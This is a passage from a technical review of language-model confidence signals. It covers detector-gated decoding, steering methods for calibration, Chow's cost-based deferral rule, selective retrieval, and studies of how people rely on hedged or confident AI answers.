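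The system first generates an answer with greedy decoding. If CLAP flags it, the system generates a second answer with either DoLa or random sampling, and CLAP checks that one too. If CLAP flags both, the system abstains. DoLa does not change the model's activations, so the same detector can check both answers.

Suresh and colleagues tested the DoLa version with three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna) on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. Averaging the six combinations and converting their percentages gives these results for every 100 questions:

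| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| DoLa on every question | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| DoLa on flagged answers only | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Abstaining on flagged answers | 33 | 15 | 52 |
| DoLa on flagged answers, abstaining if flagged again | 48 | 25 | 27 |

Using DoLa selectively gave more correct answers than using it everywhere, because it left most of the correct answers unchanged. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, applying DoLa to every question lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 48.6%, while applying it only to flagged answers lowered accuracy to 56.3%. Compared with abstaining immediately, trying again produced 15 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones.

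Some of the accuracy gain may come from formatting. With greedy decoding, Alpaca and Vicuna scored only about 43% on StrategyQA, below the roughly 50% that guessing would get on its yes-or-no questions. Many of their answers probably didn't end in a clear yes or no. DoLa raised both scores by about 17 points, far more than the 1 to 4 points that Chuang and colleagues reported for LLaMA models on this test.

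CLAP's performance depends heavily on the model and the training data. Its average AUROC on greedy answers was 0.887 for Vicuna but 0.690 for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where a measure computed from token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.697. Training used 5,000 TriviaQA questions or 1,832 StrategyQA questions, each with several labelled answers. A LLaMA detector trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.820 on the TriviaQA test but only 0.574 on questions about which country a city is in. CLAP can provide a useful error signal alongside DoLa, but it seems to need labelled answers from the deployment task.

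### Steering towards better confidence

Earlier measurements suggested that truthfulness steering such as ITI can worsen calibration. Four other methods steer with confidence as an explicit target. None of them was tested on a model just after an intervention had raised its accuracy and damaged its error signal, so the tests show what kind of repair each method can make, but not whether it would reverse a particular loss.

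CORAL, the method that Miao and colleagues compared with ITI, corrects a model's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question. A small neural network takes the activations for each option and predicts how far that option's probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL shifts these predictions so they add up to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, replaces any negative results with zero and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives A 50% and B 40%, and the predicted corrections are −20 and +20 points, A falls to 30% and B rises to 60%, so CORAL can change the model's answer as well as its confidence.

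On RACE's reading comprehension questions, CORAL raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.4% to 74.9% with almost no change in ECE. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2%, and ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.033. The network needs labelled questions, but they don't have to come from the deployment task. After training on 10,000 questions from RACE and CommonsenseQA, it worked on four other tests. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.037.

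Miao and colleagues didn't report AUROC for CORAL, but their Brier scores roughly indicate discrimination. If they scored only the top option, as seems likely, resolution on RACE fell from about 0.04 to 0.03 for Mistral. The uncertainty term also fell, because the model made fewer errors, and resolution stayed at about a sixth of that term. CORAL therefore probably kept discrimination about the same while correcting many errors. It needs a fixed list of options and has to run the model for each one, so it doesn't directly apply to free text.

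In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied stated confidence using two directions in the model's activations. One tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly, and the other controls how much confidence it states. The two were almost at right angles, which helps explain why stated confidence can be uninformative even when the activations contain information about errors.

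Their method uses a probe to estimate how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. It then steers the model's stated confidence towards that estimate, using the steering strength that produced a similar confidence on other questions. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The model states its confidence in a separate run, so its answers don't change.

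Because the target differs from question to question, adaptive steering should improve discrimination as well as calibration, although Miao and Ungar didn't report AUROC. It can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because the probe makes its estimate before the model answers. Steering also adds no information about errors beyond the probe's estimate, so a system could report that estimate directly instead of averaging 50 steered confidence statements per question, as Miao and Ungar did. The confidence direction worked on other datasets without retraining, but they tested the complete method only on mathematics, with a probe trained on labelled mathematics problems.

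*Wired for Overconfidence* describes a simpler method that subtracts the same vector for every answer. To find the vector, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answers with the correct ones, and measured how the activations changed just before the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, subtracting the vector from ten components of Llama 3.2 3B lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.020.

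That result probably came with a loss of discrimination. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.302, which is about what a model would get if it stated 50% confidence in every answer and was right 20% of the time, so the model's accuracy seems to have been about 20%. At that accuracy, always stating 20% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.160. The steered model scored 0.161, so its confidence was probably almost uninformative. A weaker setting had a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, which suggests that it preserved more of the error signal.

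A control experiment on Qwen2.5 3B helps explain why this vector is poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the model's wrong answer with a different but plausible wrong answer reduced the model's preference for high confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right answer. The vector therefore doesn't specifically reflect whether an answer is correct. Steering needs fewer labelled examples than a large classifier, but Platt scaling achieved a lower ECE on all four combinations of model and test that the researchers compared.

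*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* makes the correction depend on the answer. After solving a mathematics problem, the model says "yes" or "no" when asked if it is confident, and the researchers use the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Before the model says either word, a probe on a middle layer estimates the chance that a "yes" would be attached to a wrong answer. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers, more strongly when the estimate is higher. The researchers trained the scaling factors to change "yes" to "no" for wrong answers and keep "yes" for right ones.

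| Model and method | AUROC | ECE | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no steering | 0.665 | 0.219 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, same shift for every answer | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, probe-gated | 0.903 | 0.117 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no steering | 0.768 | 0.263 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, same shift for every answer | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
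| Gemma 3 4B, probe-gated | 0.817 | 0.169 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that steering can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Intervening on five tokens before the last one worked even better for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.911 and an ECE of 0.092. It changed only 5.1% of the right answers from "yes" to "no". The same change made the correction much weaker for Gemma.

The method needs labelled answers. The researchers trained and tested it on problems from the same mathematics collection, so its performance on other tasks is unknown. They also don't report the probe's AUROC on the test problems. If the probe's AUROC is as high as the steered confidence's, a system could use the probe's estimate to flag doubtful answers without changing the model's activations.

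## When a reliable error signal is worth more than a small accuracy gain

An error signal is useful only if someone can act on it, for example by withholding a doubtful answer, searching for documents or asking a person. Whether it is worth more than a few points of accuracy depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome these alternatives are.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a deferral costs d and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a chance e of being wrong, giving it costs eL on average, so deferring is cheaper when

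e > d/L

If a wrong answer costs a company €100 and a human review costs €10, the system should send a human every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Engineers call this Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes it as the best rejection rule for pattern recognition systems.

The deferral cost, d, has to include the reviewer's mistakes. If a review costs 5% as much as a wrong answer, L, and the reviewer gets 10% of the deferred questions wrong, then d is 0.15L. Deferred questions tend to be hard, so a developer should measure the reviewer's error rate on those.

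The cost of an error and the cost of deferring can be hard to put in the same unit, for example when one is harm to a patient and the other is minutes of a doctor's time. A developer can instead set the highest acceptable error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or set the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer when the expected cost of an error is below a threshold and defer when it is above.

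### Costs for models A and B

Models A and B, from the earlier example, are 80% and 83% accurate on 1,000 questions. A makes 40 errors in its 700 high-confidence answers (5.7%) and 160 in the other 300 (53.3%). Each wrong answer adds a loss of L, and each deferred question adds a loss of d. If d/L is between A's two error rates, A should answer the 700 and defer the 300, for a total loss of 40L + 300d. Each of B's answers has a 17% chance of error, so B should either answer everything, for a loss of 170L, or defer everything, for a loss of 1,000d.

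| d/L | A's cheapest policy | A's cost | B's cheapest policy | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Defer all | 50L | Defer all | 50L |
| 0.1 | Defer 300 | 70L | Defer all | 100L |
| 0.2 | Defer 300 | 100L | Answer all | 170L |
| 0.5 | Defer 300 | 190L | Answer all | 170L |
| 0.6 | Answer all | 200L | Answer all | 170L |

A costs less than B when d/L is between about 0.06 and 0.43. Its advantage peaks at 79L, when the ratio is 0.17, while B's advantage never exceeds 30L. A model with uninformative confidence would need 90% accuracy to match A at a ratio of 0.2, and 93% at 0.1. An informative signal is therefore most valuable when errors are expensive and the fallback is much cheaper.

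But A's signal stops helping when the ratio falls below 0.057, because errors are then so harmful that even its high-confidence answers are too risky to give. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor in real models and lowered it by combining measures such as semantic entropy with a probe's estimate of correctness. The combination helped on most of their tests, with the clearest exception being semantic entropy on MedicalQA, their hardest question set. There, adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets.

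The cost model also shows that a lower AUROC can be harmless. Model C has a lower AUROC than A only because it corrects 100 of A's low-confidence errors. Its cost is the same as A's at ratios up to 0.2 and lower than A's at higher ratios.

### Setting the threshold

Chow's rule depends only on whether an answer's chance of being right is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a ratio of 0.2 as an example. At that ratio, a system should give any answer with more than an 80% chance of being right, whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

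Miscalibration does harm when it moves answers across the threshold. Suppose model A reports 99% confidence in its high band and 90% in its low band. At a ratio of 0.2, a system that relied on those numbers would answer everything and incur a loss of 200L, which is twice what A's loss should be and more than B's 170L. Recalibration would remove the extra loss.

Chow's rule needs exact probabilities to be optimal, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these are impossible to get in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of data when the probabilities are wrong. For a language model, this could mean separate thresholds for medical and legal questions if it is more overconfident about one than the other.

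Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold *t* stated in the question. This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t), so d/L is 1 − t. A model has what they call behavioral calibration if it answers or declines correctly at any stated threshold. It doesn't have to report a probability.

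*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to answer only when their confidence meets a threshold that the user sets in the prompt, so the system needs no separate rule for turning confidence into a decision. According to the paper, an earlier method with the same aim failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds. Decisions about whether to answer don't, on their own, rank the answers the model gives, so a reviewer with limited time can't tell which to check first.

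### Retrieving documents only when needed

Searching for documents is a fallback that uses few resources and needs no human help. Xie and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA with the original Qwen3 4B model and the copy they had trained with SFT. The system first answers without documents and measures its confidence in that answer. If its confidence is below a threshold, it retrieves up to five documents, answers again and keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence.

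The last column below adds each gain to the model's accuracy without retrieval, which was 54.2% for the original model and 52.5% for the SFT model.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.86 | 62.1% |
| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.09 | 63.3% |
| Original | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.62 | 64.8% |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.77 | 72.0% |
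| SFT | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.76 | 53.3% |
| SFT | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.31 | 60.8% |
| SFT | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.75 | 71.3% |
| SFT | 0.9 | 83.5% | 19.66 | 72.2% |
| SFT | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.75 | 72.3% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly affected how often the original model retrieved documents, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The same change raised the SFT model's retrieval rate from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model got 95% of the possible gain while retrieving for 58% of the questions.

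The SFT model's better error signal did not make it more accurate than the original at every retrieval rate. With retrieval on about a fifth of the questions, it gained slightly more per search, but it had started 1.7 points lower and still scored below the original. Its advantage was that it could retrieve for a larger share of questions and still choose them well.

The original model might have reached those rates too. Among the 60% of answers whose average confidence rounds to 100%, accuracy still rose from 45% in the least confident tenth to 94% in the most confident. A threshold extremely close to 1, or one chosen by rank, could have used that information. Xie and colleagues did not try this, so their comparison reflects both badly scaled confidence and poorer discrimination.

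For the SFT model, the first fifth of the searches produced one extra right answer for every 2.3 searches, but raising the retrieval rate from 58% to 100% produced only one for every 42. Searching every time instead of selectively would therefore make sense only if avoiding a wrong answer were worth more than about 42 searches.

### The price of withholding answers

Yona and colleagues argue that withholding doubtful answers will always make a model less useful, because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. In their view, developers have reduced factual errors mostly by teaching models more facts, and much less by improving models' ability to recognise what they don't know. They conjecture that models may not contain the information needed for a perfect separation. If so, a model that declines often enough to avoid errors must also withhold many right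 answers, a loss they call the "utility tax".

As evidence, they cite results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors often declined to answer and gave fewer right answers. They also cite probes that work poorly on new kinds of question, and an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate rule-breaking but not factual errors. None of this proves that models can't get better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Xie and colleagues' SFT model had an AUROC of 0.91 on TriviaQA, above the usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report, although it was trained partly on questions from the same source.

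In their simulation, a model discarded 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. This understates the loss of right answers in one respect, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly and decline 59, so 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong. The confidence distributions they used imply that reducing that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

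Deferring questions can still be sensible with a mediocre confidence signal if a deferral does much less harm than an error. At the simulation's 5% setting, the most doubtful answers the model still gives have about an 18% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule, that is the right place to stop if the loss from a deferral is 18% of L, the loss from an error. The total loss for 100 questions would then be about 16L, compared with 25L for answering everything, a reduction of more than a third.

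Yona and colleagues would instead have the model answer but hedge when its confidence is low. Suppose each answer in a group is 60% likely to be right. Withholding them all loses the right ones, and stating them all firmly misleads people 40% of the time. A hedge lets the reader decide whether to check. If a mistake would waste ten hours, the reader should check an answer when that takes one hour, but use it as it is when checking takes five.

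Yona and colleagues aim for *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that the wording of an answer matches how consistently the model gives it. They measure consistency by sampling repeated answers and checking how much they agree, and decisiveness by how likely a reader would think the answer is to be right, judging only from its wording. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency and 1 means a perfect match, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors, because the wording only has to match the model's own behaviour, which developers can measure without knowing the right answer.

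An intervention such as RLVR can make a model's wrong answers more consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time can state it with complete confidence and still be perfectly faithful, because its stated confidence matches its consistency. Yona and colleagues call these confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They list preserving a base model's uncertainty through later training as an open problem.

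They also answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers, arguing that a model can mark a single date or line of code as doubtful without hedging the whole reply.

### Whether people heed expressed confidence

Hedging helps only if readers respond to it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time and on hedged ones less often. The study cites earlier evidence that people rely even more on statements that don't express any level of confidence. A model that just stops hedging can therefore gain as much trust as one that says it is certain.

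Participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese. They relied on 79% of strongly worded replies in Japanese and 66% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often each model's strongly worded answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong. The resulting chance that a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. The chance might be lower in real use, since the participants never saw the answer itself and so couldn't notice an implausible one.

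A study with complete answers found less benefit from showing uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with four correct and four incorrect answers from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading that marked uncertain words. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

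| Uncertainty shown | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with right AI answers | Agreement with wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each step | 64.6% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall, but no display significantly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Scores for each step reduced how often people opened a link, from 56% of questions to 32%, and how often they searched the web, from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability instead of checking other sources.

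The uncertainty signals may have been poor, so these results don't show that people ignore good ones. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and they note that such scores often show high confidence in wrong answers. They also balanced the questions between high and low uncertainty. If they did this separately for right and wrong answers, the displays carried almost no information about which answers were wrong. They cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while a more impersonal phrase worked less well.

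People may rely on cues other than a model's expressed confidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. Making people think before accepting advice can reduce overreliance, though it takes more effort.

Automated detectors may be flagging errors that readers can already see. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods of detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors, and had particular difficulty with confident errors that persisted however the researchers reworded the question. Kim and colleagues point out that a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it, so detectors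 are most needed for the errors these methods tended to miss.

### When accuracy matters more

If nobody acts on the confidence, the total loss is 200L for model A and 170L for model B, so B is better. B is also better when deferring is impossible or when the loss from a deferral is more than 43% of the loss from an error, as might be the case when a decision can't wait for a reviewer.

An outside check can also make confidence less valuable. Software tests can reject a faulty program, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof. If a free check catches every error, each error costs only as much as a deferral, d. When both models answer everything, A then costs 200d and B costs 170d, so the more accurate model is the better choice at any value of d. Confidence could still save money if the check were expensive. Xie and colleagues suggest running code only when the model has low confidence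 in it, though they did not test this.

Many checks miss some errors. If the check catches 90% of the errors in each of A's confidence bands and in B's answers, and never rejects a right answer, the costs are:

- A, deferring its low-confidence band: 4L + 336d
- B, answering everything: 17L + 153d

With the check, B costs less than A when d/L is 0.2, although A cost far less without it. The range of d/L in which A is better shifts from between 0.06 and 0.43 to between about 0.006 and 0.07. A good check therefore favours the more accurate model in most ordinary uses, but not when a missed error costs vastly more than a deferral. If an error costs 100 times as much as a deferral, A's total cost is 7.4L, while B's lowest possible total is 10L, which it reaches by deferring everything.
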